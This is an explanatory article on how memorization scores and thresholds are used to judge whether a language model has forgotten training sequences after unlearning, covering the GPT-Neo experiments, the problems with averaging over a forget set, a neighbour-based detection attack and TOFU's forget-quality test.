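# Memorization thresholds for deciding when a language model has forgotten a training sequence

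## What a memorization score measures and what a threshold decides

A language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of documents to predict how a text continues. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, stock phrases and facts that many documents repeat, but it also stores some passages almost word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and obtained a near-perfect copy of the whole book. This was an exception, as most of the 14 models they tested had not memorized most of the 200 books in the sample.

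A memorization score measures how readily a model reproduces a particular sequence. If the score is above a set threshold, the model counts as still retaining the sequence, and if it is at or below the threshold, the model counts as having forgotten it. Such a rule matters most when someone has to decide whether a deletion demanded by another party is complete.

### Requests for deletion

Many of these demands concern privacy. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the Korean chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after generating the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. European data protection law gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", and *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (Lee, Rim and colleagues, 2024) names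 the California Consumer Privacy Act as a second legal basis. Deleting a person's records from the dataset does not change a model already trained on them, and training a new model for every request costs too much. The proposed alternative is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen training data, the forget set, had never been part of its training.

In July 2026, *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that the Munich regional court had ordered Suno, an AI music generation company, to pay damages in a copyright suit by the German collecting society GEMA. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court counted memorization inside the model as a reproduction separate from the copies in the outputs. Suno's system is not a language model, but authors could make the same argument about language models. US copyright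 law, as Cooper and colleagues point out, allows the destruction of infringing copies, so a court that regarded a model as such a copy could order its destruction.

Every score described below takes an exact sequence as input, but real unlearning requests seldom supply one. Jha and Allouah (2026) write in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song usually does not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates in a trillion-token collection support that behaviour.

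### Tokens, prefixes and decoding

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given any sequence of tokens, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

A language model's decoding method determines how it picks each token from the probabilities it computes. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the output varies between attempts. Common variants restrict sampling to the k most probable tokens at each step (top-k sampling) or adjust the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring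 memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that many commercial models sample and that users can often choose the method.

To test for memorization, researchers split a sequence into a prefix, which they give to the model as a prompt, and a suffix, which they check. Fifty tokens for each is a common choice. They can let the model continue the prefix freely and compare the result with the true suffix. Or they can use teacher forcing, where they feed in the true text and measure the probability the model gives each suffix token based on the true tokens before it. Teacher forcing needs only a single pass through the model. Unlike free generation, it also keeps a wrong guess from affecting later predictions, because the model always sees the true preceding tokens.

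### The main scores

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be the sequence, and let $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability the model assigns to token $x_t$ given the tokens before it.

Exact greedy match is the bluntest score. With the first $a$ tokens as the prefix, it equals 1 if greedy decoding returns the suffix token for token and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{match}(x) = \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{greedy}(x_{1:a}) = x_{a+1:T}\right]$$

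The research literature calls a sequence that passes "discoverably extractable", and model developers often publish the rate at which training text passes.

Memorization accuracy (MA) gives partial credit. It is the share of tokens that the model ranks first when given the true preceding tokens:

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{v}\, p(v \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\right]$$

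The sum starts at the second token, the first with any text before it. The measure comes from *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), in which Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues used it to track how models of different sizes memorize data during training. They note that it can also be seen simply as accuracy. This is a weakness in a deletion test, because a model can predict a text accurately for reasons other than memory.

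Extraction likelihood (EL), which Jang and colleagues introduced, looks at what the model writes by itself. For every prefix length, the model continues the text, and the score records how many of the runs of $n$ tokens (n-grams) in its continuation also occur in the true one:

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\mathrm{OVERLAP}_n\big(f(x_{<t}),\, x_{\geq t}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{OVERLAP}_n(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of n-grams of } a \text{ that also occur in } b}{\text{number of n-grams of } a}$$

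Here $f(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation, which Jang and colleagues produce by greedy decoding. They set $n = 10$ because they regard ten correct tokens in a row as a successful extraction. A larger $n$ makes this standard stricter.

Generation probability is the chance that the model, sampling from the prefix, outputs exactly the suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix tokens:

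$$q(x) = \prod_{t=a+1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The probabilities in this product are those after the decoding method has adjusted them. Under top-k sampling with $k = 40$, the product is zero if any suffix token ranks 41st or lower. Under greedy decoding, the product can only be 0 or 1, so exact greedy match is a special case of this measure.

Generation probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token suffix has a generation probability of about 0.5%, and a 100-token suffix has one of about 0.0027%. A threshold for generation probability therefore means little without the length of the suffix.

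### One sequence, two models

Take an invented sequence of six tokens, "Nora hid the key under slate", with "Nora" as the prefix. Suppose that two models give its remaining tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Model A: probability (rank) | Model B: probability (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| hid | 0.60 (1st) | 0.95 (1st) |
| the | 0.50 (1st) | 0.45 (2nd, behind "a" at 0.50) |
| key | 0.40 (1st) | 0.95 (1st) |
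| under | 0.50 (1st) | 0.95 (1st) |
| slate | 0.40 (1st) | 0.95 (1st) |

Model A ranks all five tokens first, so its MA is 5/5, or 100%. Model B misses one and has an MA of 4/5, or 80%. The generation probabilities run the other way:

- Model A: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.024, or 2.4%
- Model B: 0.95 × 0.45 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.367, or 36.7%

Sampling from model B produces the full sentence about once in three attempts, compared with roughly once in forty for model A. But greedy decoding reproduces the sentence from model A and not from model B, which outputs "a" instead of "the". If model B then continues with "key under slate", two of the four two-token runs in its output ("key under" and "under slate") occur in the true text, so the overlap for that prompt is one half.

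The verdicts also depend on which score is used. With a threshold of 90% on MA, model A retains the sentence and model B has forgotten it. A threshold of 10% on generation probability reverses both verdicts.

Real models behave like this too. Hayes and colleagues describe a 50-token suffix in which the model Pythia 12B ranks every token first except the 37th, which it ranks second. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token at that point and does not return to the suffix, so the sequence counts as not extractable. Top-k sampling generates the same suffix with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts to get it.

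Lee and colleagues object that MA and EL ignore the probabilities themselves, so a true token ranked second can still leak through sampling. Their alternative, remnant memorization accuracy, averages the probabilities of the true tokens. It gives 48% for model A and 85% for model B, which ranks them in the same order as generation probability does. They also unlearned sequences from three copies of GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model, and stopped unlearning in each copy when a different score reached its threshold. The copy stopped using remnant memorization accuracy reproduced the least of the original text under sampling. This is some evidence for the score, though a stricter threshold on MA or EL might have done as well.

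### Two verdicts and two errors

Any threshold can go wrong in two ways.

| Verdict | The model does retain the sequence | The model holds no more of it than of text it never saw |
|---|---|---|
| "Retained" (score above the threshold) | Correct | False alarm |
| "Forgotten" (score at or below the threshold) | Missed leak | Correct |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more memorized sequences to be missed. If the scores of memorized and unmemorized sequences overlap, no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

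A threshold of zero fails because it treats any successful prediction as a trace of the training data, and a model also predicts much of a text it never saw. Any competent model continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday". Jang and colleagues found that on unseen text, the GPT-Neo models still rank the correct next token first about a third of the time.

A model can also reproduce a short passage exactly without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages dated before the end of its training data, and did the same with 5,000 later passages as unseen controls. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The controls gave a false-alarm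 floor of 1.84%, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the rate on training passages fell to 0.74% and the floor to 0.04%, and that floor rested on a single match that turned out to be contamination from the training data. Matches on long suffixes are therefore much better evidence of memorization, though they are far less common.

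The prompt matters as much as the length. An instruction to repeat a given sentence works equally well on training text and new text. Cooper and colleagues also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that elicits a target sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

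In the same work, a score below the threshold supports no conclusion about whether the model memorized the sequence, because another prompt or decoding method might still bring it out. That rule suits a researcher who wants to prove memorization. But someone answering a deletion request needs evidence that the text is gone, which a low score on one test cannot provide.

### Three meanings of "forgotten"

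People disagree over thresholds partly because "forgotten" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, a model has forgotten a sequence when it no longer reproduces it, and many unlearning methods aim only for this. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes techniques that block the output by altering the prompt, the model's internal states or its final token scores, and says they are appealing because full erasure is hard to guarantee. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), hostile prompts or a different decoding method may still recover the text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) cautions against treating suppression and removal as interchangeable when the aim is to comply with a law. The Munich judgment shows why, because if the copy inside the model infringes, filtering the outputs leaves that infringement in place.

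In a second sense, a model has forgotten a sequence when the sequence is no more predictable to it than text it never saw. This definition takes into account the probabilities behind the model's output, but the result depends on which unseen text is used for comparison. A software licence is easier to predict than a poem, whether or not either was in the training data.

In the third and most demanding sense, a model has forgotten a sequence only if nobody could tell it apart from a model trained without that sequence. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. In their view, untraining has to remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. A model that never trained on those examples may still predict some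 of them correctly, because it generalizes from the rest of its data.

A model can therefore meet one standard and fail another. A sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about "careless people" appears on many web pages, and Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 30B completes it with a probability of 35.2%. A model trained without the novel might well complete it too, and would then meet the third standard for the novel's copy of the sentence while failing the first two. Conversely, an unlearning method can push a sequence's score far below that of ordinary unseen text. The resulting model meets the first two standards but differs from a model that was never trained on the sequence.

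Four rules for choosing the threshold follow from these meanings. Under the unseen-text rule, a sequence counts as forgotten when its score is no higher than the average score of text the model never saw. The retrained-model rule replaces that average with the score the same sequence receives from a model trained without the forget set. Under a third rule, the evaluator fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and uses controls to find the threshold that meets it, as in the conformal test of Cooper and colleagues. Under the extraction rule, a sequence counts as forgotten when the model would be unlikely to produce it in as many attempts as a realistic user or attacker could make.

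## Forgotten when it scores no higher than unseen text

Jang and colleagues proposed the unseen-text rule in October 2022. Their version compares a sequence with the average for unseen text on both extraction likelihood (EL) and memorization accuracy (MA), and the sequence counts as forgotten only if neither score is above that average:

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) \le \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'} \mathrm{EL}_n(x') \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MA}(x) \le \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'} \mathrm{MA}(x')$$

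Here $D'$ is a collection of unseen sequences and $|D'|$ is the number of sequences in it. The right-hand side of each condition is a single number, so an evaluator can compute the two thresholds once per model and reuse them for every later request. The rule takes little compute because it doesn't require training a second model for comparison.

A sequence that meets both conditions may still be open to extraction attacks, though Jang and colleagues treat it as safe from them. Both scores use the model's most likely token at each step, and sampling can produce a suffix that greedy decoding misses, as in the Pythia 12B example above.

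### From unseen text to a threshold

The experiments used GPT-Neo in three sizes, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection that includes web pages, books, program code, court opinions and emails. Jang and colleagues drew 10,000 sequences of 200 tokens each from the Pile's validation portion, which the models did not train on, keeping the same mix of domains as in the training data. They scored every sequence with greedy decoding, counting runs of ten tokens for EL, and used the average score on each of the two measures as its threshold.

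The sequences to be deleted came from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a public set of 15,000 passages from the Pile that are fairly easy to extract. In the main experiment, the researchers drew 32 at random and unlearned them together, and repeated this with five random draws. They used gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the chosen sequences less probable, the opposite of ordinary training. They stopped when the average scores of the 32 sequences had fallen below both thresholds.

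| Model | EL threshold | EL before and after | MA threshold | MA before and after | Passes over the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 4.99% | 30.9% → 1.0% | 29.94% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 17.2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5.68% | 67.6% → 1.9% | 33.27% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 13.8 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 5.53% | 70.4% → 1.6% | 34.02% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 10.8 |

One passage was a page from a HarperCollins book listing the publisher's offices and their addresses. Before unlearning, GPT-Neo 1.3B reproduced the rest of the passage in full when given the first 100 tokens. After unlearning, only about 3% of the rest matched, and the output moved from the Canadian office to invented marketing copy.

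### Memorization accuracy decides when to stop

At the stopping point, EL was far below its threshold and MA only slightly below, so the MA condition was harder to meet and in practice determined how long unlearning lasted. Jang and colleagues also tried a laxer stopping point, at which GPT-Neo scored lower on the forget set than OPT, a family of models trained on deduplicated data. At that point, the smallest GPT-Neo model already met the EL condition, with an EL of 3.7%, but its MA of 50.1% was still 20 percentage points too high.

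This probably explains why the choice of $n$ made so little difference. For the 1.3B model, Jang and colleagues recomputed the EL threshold with runs of 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens and got 7.85%, 5.68%, 4.07% and 2.66%. The threshold falls as $n$ grows because longer runs are less likely to match by chance. They then unlearned the same kind of forget set to each of these thresholds and tested the resulting models on nine question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy was between 49.85% and 49.93% in all four cases. The MA threshold was 33.27% each time, so the models needed about the same amount of unlearning whatever the value of $n$.

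Both scores are also averages over the positions in a sequence, so they can miss a short secret. Suppose that the last 20 tokens of a 200-token passage are a home address, and that the model has forgotten the rest of the passage but still completes the address perfectly once the prompt reaches it. EL covers 190 prefix lengths, and only the last ten lead to a match, so the EL is 10/190, or 5.3%. That is below the threshold of 5.68% for GPT-Neo 1.3B. The address adds 20 correct tokens out of 199 to the MA, or about 10%, and the MA would stay below its threshold of 33.27% even if the model guessed another 46 tokens correctly. The passage would count as forgotten, although anyone who typed the text before the address would get the address. An evaluator who knows which part is sensitive can avoid this by scoring that part separately, against unseen passages of the same length.

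A model can meet the forgetting criteria without losing any information from its parameters. In one comparison, Jang and colleagues changed only how GPT-Neo decoded text. They blended the model's next-token scores with a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, until the output met the criteria. EL fell to 0.0% for all three model sizes, and MA fell to between 21.4% and 27.4%. Anyone with a copy of the model could undo this by returning to ordinary decoding. The blending also made the models much worse at dialogue.

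Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds depend on which sequences go into $D'$. They also acknowledge that trying every prefix length is a naive way of varying the strength of an attack, and that a real attacker may use more complicated methods. They cite work on image models which suggests that deleting one person's data can weaken the privacy of others.

### Later uses of the rule

Other researchers soon used the rule to judge new unlearning methods. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested methods on the same three GPT-Neo models, with forget sets of 32 sequences from the same challenge. They counted a run as successful if both EL and MA on the forget set fell below those for a held-out validation set within 20 passes. Much of their work concerned low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters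 unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here around 1% of the total. After 20 passes, one variant on GPT-Neo 1.3B had an average EL of 1.7% and an average MA of 44.6%, which comfortably met the EL condition but not the MA condition. The version they recommend reached 0.5% and 29.6% in 13 passes.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used only one of the test's two scores. They stopped unlearning a sample or group of samples when MA fell below a specified threshold, so that they could compare unlearning methods under equal conditions. They found that the ranking of two methods could reverse depending on which samples they chose for deletion. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, August 2025), a review of the field, gives the original rule, which requires both scores to be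 below the average for a validation corpus.

The GPT-Neo figures are out of date because the models are from 2021. Llama 3.1 70B, the model that reproduced the Harry Potter book, has about 26 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-Neo in these experiments. Feng and colleagues had already moved to models with seven billion parameters, such as Llama 2. Anyone who applies the rule to a current model has to compute the thresholds again.

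### What the average of a forget set hides

The rule is written for one sequence at a time. But when Jang and colleagues unlearned 32 sequences together, they compared the group's average score with the threshold, which they called an approximation of the individual scores. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) tested how good this approximation is.

They took 32 easily extracted sequences of 200 tokens and applied gradient ascent until the average MA was at or below 33%, the threshold for GPT-Neo 1.3B. The set then met the usual criterion for forgetting, but five sequences still had an MA above 60%. Eight others had fallen below 10%, which lowered the average enough to offset the high scores. If each sequence had come from a different person, five people would have been told their text was deleted while the model still predicted most of it.

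This unevenness is expected because some sequences are much harder to unlearn than others. In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues ran ten passes of gradient ascent on GPT-Neo 1.3B, using eight sequences at a time from a single domain. EL fell to 0.0% for emails and software licences but was still 12.1% for court opinions. To explain such differences, Feng and colleagues added small random changes to a model's parameters and measured how much the probability of each sequence changed. Sequences whose probability hardly changed needed more updates to meet the stopping condition. Text that occurs often in the training data tended to behave this way, as did text to which the model gave a high probability from the start. When a forget set mixes hard and easy sequences, its average will therefore reach the threshold after some sequences have been unlearned too much and before others have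 been unlearned enough.

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou proposed counting the sequences that end up at either extreme. Once the average has met the threshold, they count every sequence in the forget set $D_f$ whose MA lies outside a lower and an upper bound:

$$c(D_f) = \sum_{x \in D_f} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{MA}(x) < 15\% \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{MA}(x) > 60\%\right]$$

They chose the bounds of 15% and 60% by experiment and say that suitable values depend on the training data. The upper bound is there because a sequence that scores above it may still leak. The lower bound needs more explanation, because a low score looks like successful forgetting.

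### Why a very low score can betray a sequence

Gradient ascent keeps lowering a passage's probability for as long as it runs, so the passage can become far less probable than similar text the model was never trained on. Someone who examines the model's probabilities can notice this and conclude that the passage was in the training data and was later removed. Researchers on image models call this the Streisand effect, because trying to hide something can draw attention to it.

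Bărbulescu and Triantafillou built an attack on this principle. For a passage $x$, the attacker masks some of the words and uses another language model to fill the gaps, which gives a set of slightly reworded neighbours $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$. The attacker then compares the loss of the original with the average loss of the neighbours, where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text. The attacker flags the passage if the gap is larger than a chosen value $\gamma$:

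$$\left|\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}_i)\right| > \gamma$$

The model did not train on the neighbours, so their loss is roughly what the original's would be if the model had never trained on it either. The formula uses the absolute difference, so it detects both memorized passages, whose loss is much lower than their neighbours', and passages that have gone through too much gradient ascent, whose loss is much higher.

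The attack was tested on 128 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, as members and 128 dialogues from SAMSum, a summarization dataset, as non-members. Before unlearning, the attack identified 60% of the emails without wrongly flagging any dialogue. Gradient ascent on the emails, which was meant to remove them, raised that share to 90%.

Business emails and chat dialogues differ in style, which may account for some of the separation at both points. This is less likely to explain the rise from 60% to 90%, because the texts were the same before and after. More importantly, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou describe the over-unlearned emails as extractable, but their attack requires the full text and access to the model's probabilities, and it reveals only that the model trained on the text. Revealing this matters little to a publisher who wants to keep a novel out of a chatbot's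 answers, but it could matter a great deal to a person who wants to hide any connection with a document, such as a patient named in a leaked medical file.

### Unlearning each sequence to its own level

As a remedy, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou propose selective gradient ascent, which updates the model only on sequences whose MA exceeds a preset ceiling, 70% in their experiments. After each pass, the program scores the whole forget set again and updates the list of sequences above the ceiling. If none remain but the average MA still exceeds the threshold, the program works on whichever sequence currently has the highest score, and repeats this until the average passes. A sequence that has already dropped to a low score receives no further updates of its own, so its score is less likely to fall far enough to reveal that it was unlearned.

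They compared this with other approaches. Task arithmetic first trains the model further on the forget set, records how the parameters change, and then subtracts a multiple of that change from the original parameters. They expected this to work poorly on text the model had already memorized, since further training would hardly change the parameters. They therefore also tried a combination that starts with selective gradient ascent and switches to task arithmetic once the average MA falls to 50%. The table shows how many of 16 sequences fell outside the bounds of 15% and 60%, averaged over five forget sets.

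| Method | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 13.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.0 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Selective gradient ascent | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Selective gradient ascent, then task arithmetic | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Blended decoding, parameters unchanged | 8.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

With 32 sequences, gradient ascent left between 9.0 and 11.6 outliers, depending on model size, while selective gradient ascent left between 2.0 and 3.2. Roughly a third of a forget set could end up at an extreme even though the set's average passed. Outliers made up a smaller share of much larger forget sets. With 512 sequences, gradient ascent left 9.4 outliers, or less than 2%, and task arithmetic left 4.6, fewer than the 6.6 left by selective gradient ascent.

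Bărbulescu and Triantafillou found a similar pattern when they measured the gap in loss between each unlearned sequence and its reworded neighbours. Unseen text had gaps of 0 to 0.5. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, 19 sequences fell in that range after selective gradient ascent, but only seven did after ordinary gradient ascent. The ordinary method also left 16 sequences with a gap of 4 or more, while the selective method left none.

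The outlier counts are an imperfect measure of privacy because they combine sequences that score too high with those that score too low, so a reader cannot tell how many of the remaining outliers are possible leaks. The method's ceiling of 70% is also higher than the 60% upper bound used for the counts, so a sequence that settles between the two is counted as an outlier even though the method allows it.

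### Counting probability as well as rank

A sequence with a moderate MA can still leak if the model ranks some of its true tokens a close second. The risk is greater when researchers stop unlearning as soon as MA falls to the threshold, and when the unlearning method promotes the runner-up token. The loss function of Cha and colleagues does this by lowering the true token's probability relative to its strongest competitor's.

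Remnant memorization accuracy (RMA), the score that Lee and colleagues designed for such cases, averages the probabilities of the true tokens:

$$\mathrm{RMA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

They kept the unseen-text rule and added RMA as a third condition, so a sequence counts as forgotten only if its EL, MA and RMA are all below their averages for unseen text. The table gives the MA and RMA thresholds, and the average RMA of forget sets of 32 sequences before and after gradient ascent.

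| Model | MA threshold | RMA threshold | RMA before | RMA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 48.7% | 41.5% | 71.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 54.2% | 48.1% | 88.3% | 42.5% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 55.5% | 49.6% | 90.7% | 41.8% |
| OPT 125M | 40.1% | 31.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% |
| OPT 1.3B | 46.4% | 38.4% | 60.6% | 30.9% |
| OPT 2.7B | 47.7% | 39.9% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Lee and colleagues' MA thresholds for GPT-Neo are much higher than those of Jang and colleagues, who had 33.27% for the 1.3B model. Lee and colleagues followed the same procedure but drew their unseen text from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, such as the books and film subtitles. Their copy of GPT-Neo 1.3B passed with an average MA of 47.3%, which is 14 percentage points too high to pass the older threshold.

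RMA is often the strictest of the three conditions, though not always. In one run on OPT 125M, gradient ascent met the EL threshold after nine passes and the MA threshold after 11. At that point the RMA was still 35.0%, above its threshold of 31.0%, and it didn't fall below that until the 14th pass. On the first forget set for OPT 1.3B, the model that met the MA threshold had already met the RMA threshold.

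The three copies of GPT-Neo 2.7B that Lee and colleagues stopped at different thresholds also differed in how they continued the licence notice at the top of a program file. The copy stopped at the EL threshold continued the notice word for word. The copy stopped at the MA threshold continued it correctly for about a sentence, and the copy stopped at the RMA threshold for only two words.

RMA still averages over positions, so it can also miss short secrets. Suppose that GPT-Neo 1.3B gives half the tokens of a passage a probability of 95% and the rest a probability near zero. The RMA is just under 48%, low enough for the passage to count as forgotten. If the remembered tokens are consecutive, a user who samples from the right prompt has a 36% chance of getting 20 of them in a row. An evaluator could detect this by computing the generation probability of that stretch alone.

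### How well the average rule stands up

A defender of Jang and colleagues can point out that the objection about averages applies to their shortcut, not the rule itself. The formula applies to one sequence, so anyone who checks every sequence separately will notice five that score above 60%. Jang and colleagues also showed that this is feasible for single requests. They unlearned one sequence at a time in 15 runs, five per model size, and every run brought both EL and MA below the thresholds within four to 14 passes.

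It is less clear whether the individual check works for a long series of requests. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou argue that unlearning sequences one by one is no substitute for their method, because sequences share phrases and unlearning one can change another's score. Finding the best order would mean trying an enormous number of orders, but an operator only needs one that works. When Jang and colleagues unlearned 128 sequences in four groups of 32, the earlier groups stayed below the threshold while they unlearned the later ones. This is encouraging, but they judged each group by its average, which could hide individual sequences that rose back above the threshold.

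Bărbulescu and Triantafillou looked only at MA, but sequences that score above 60% on MA would probably also fail the original rule's second condition, a limit on EL. At the laxer stopping point, the forget sets for GPT-Neo 1.3B had an average MA of 62.2% and an average EL of 11.0%, about twice the permitted level. A sequence with a high MA might pose little danger if its EL were low, but these averages make that combination doubtful.

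The defence is stronger on natural variation. Unseen passages differ widely in how predictable they are, and Bărbulescu and Triantafillou accept that some spread within a forget set is normal, because some sequences contain more common phrases. They counted outliers in the forget sets but give no corresponding count for unseen text, so it is hard to judge how unusual five sequences out of 32 are. On the sample that Lee and colleagues used, the average MA of unseen text was about 55% for the two larger GPT-Neo models, so many of those passages must have scored above 60% without any memorization. This variation also counts against the original rule when evaluators apply it strictly to single sequences, because a large share of unseen passages will score above the average and would count as retained.

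Both conditions set only an upper limit, so a sequence can pass with any score below it, however low. In one of the single-sequence runs on GPT-Neo 2.7B, the MA ended at 3.0%, against a threshold of 34.02%. The rule counts this as a clear success, but few unseen passages of 200 tokens are likely to score so low, and the attack with reworded neighbours exploits this kind of anomaly. Cha and colleagues had the same problem in experiments with invented author biographies, where some runs went past the best point and made the deleted material more noticeable. They left the question of when to stop to future work. A lower limit would have to reflect how predictable the particular sequence is to a model that never trained on it, and an average over other people's text does not measure this.

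## Forgotten when the model matches one that never saw the data

A retrained model shows how predictable the disputed passage is to a model that never trained on it, while the average score of unseen text shows only how predictable other passages are. Suppose a model trained without a software licence still ranks 80% of the licence's tokens first. An unlearned model with the same score then shows no trace of the licence, although it would fail the threshold of 33% for GPT-Neo 1.3B. If a retrained model ranks 25% of a poem's tokens first, an unlearned model that scores 3% has unlearned too much. Each sequence gets its own upper and lower limit, and the evaluator doesn't have to find comparable texts.

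Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, build this comparison into their definition of memorization. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the probability that a model $\theta$ assigns to the sequence $x$, let $\theta_S$ be the model trained on everything, and let $\theta_{-F}$ be the one trained without the forget set:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[f(x;\theta_S)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[f(x;\theta_{-F})\big]$$

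The averages are taken over repeated training runs because random choices, such as data order, make each run end differently. Suppose the original model gives both a stock phrase and a phone number a probability of 50%. If retrained models give the phrase a probability of 40% and the phone number a probability of one in a million, memorization is 0.2 for the phrase and 13.1 for the phone number.

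The strictest version of the standard concerns whole models. For every set $B$ of possible models, the unlearned model $\theta_U$ must fall in $B$ about as often as a retrained one does:

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\Pr(\theta_{-F} \in B) \;\le\; \Pr(\theta_U \in B) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(\theta_{-F} \in B)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, unlearning and retraining produce exactly the same distribution of models. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one than the other. Nobody can check every possible $B$, so in practice researchers compare the unlearned and retrained models on something observable, such as their answers to a set of questions.

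### TOFU's forget quality

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made retraining practical by using a small dataset. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so that no existing model could know the facts. They then fine-tuned existing models, training them a little further on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). The retrained model is a copy of the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

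The score is the truth ratio, which measures whether a model still prefers the true answer to false ones. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and a set $A$ of five wrong answers in the same style:

$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in A} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The exponents correct for the length of the answers. One question is about the genre of an invented writer, Carmen Montenegro. The genre is historical fiction in the paraphrased answer and romance in one of the wrong answers. If a model gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.60 per token and the wrong answers 0.15 on average, the ratio is 0.25. After successful unlearning, the two probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording in the dataset, so the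 paraphrase is a better test of whether the model retains the fact. The truth ratio is therefore a broader test than the verbatim scores above.

The evaluator computes the truth ratio of every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of numbers. For any value $r$, let $F_U(r)$ and $F_R(r)$ be the shares of questions with a truth ratio of at most $r$ under the unlearned and the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between them:

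$$D = \max_r \left|F_U(r) - F_R(r)\right|$$

The forget quality is a p-value computed from $D$ and the number of questions. It is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A model passes if its forget quality is above 0.05.

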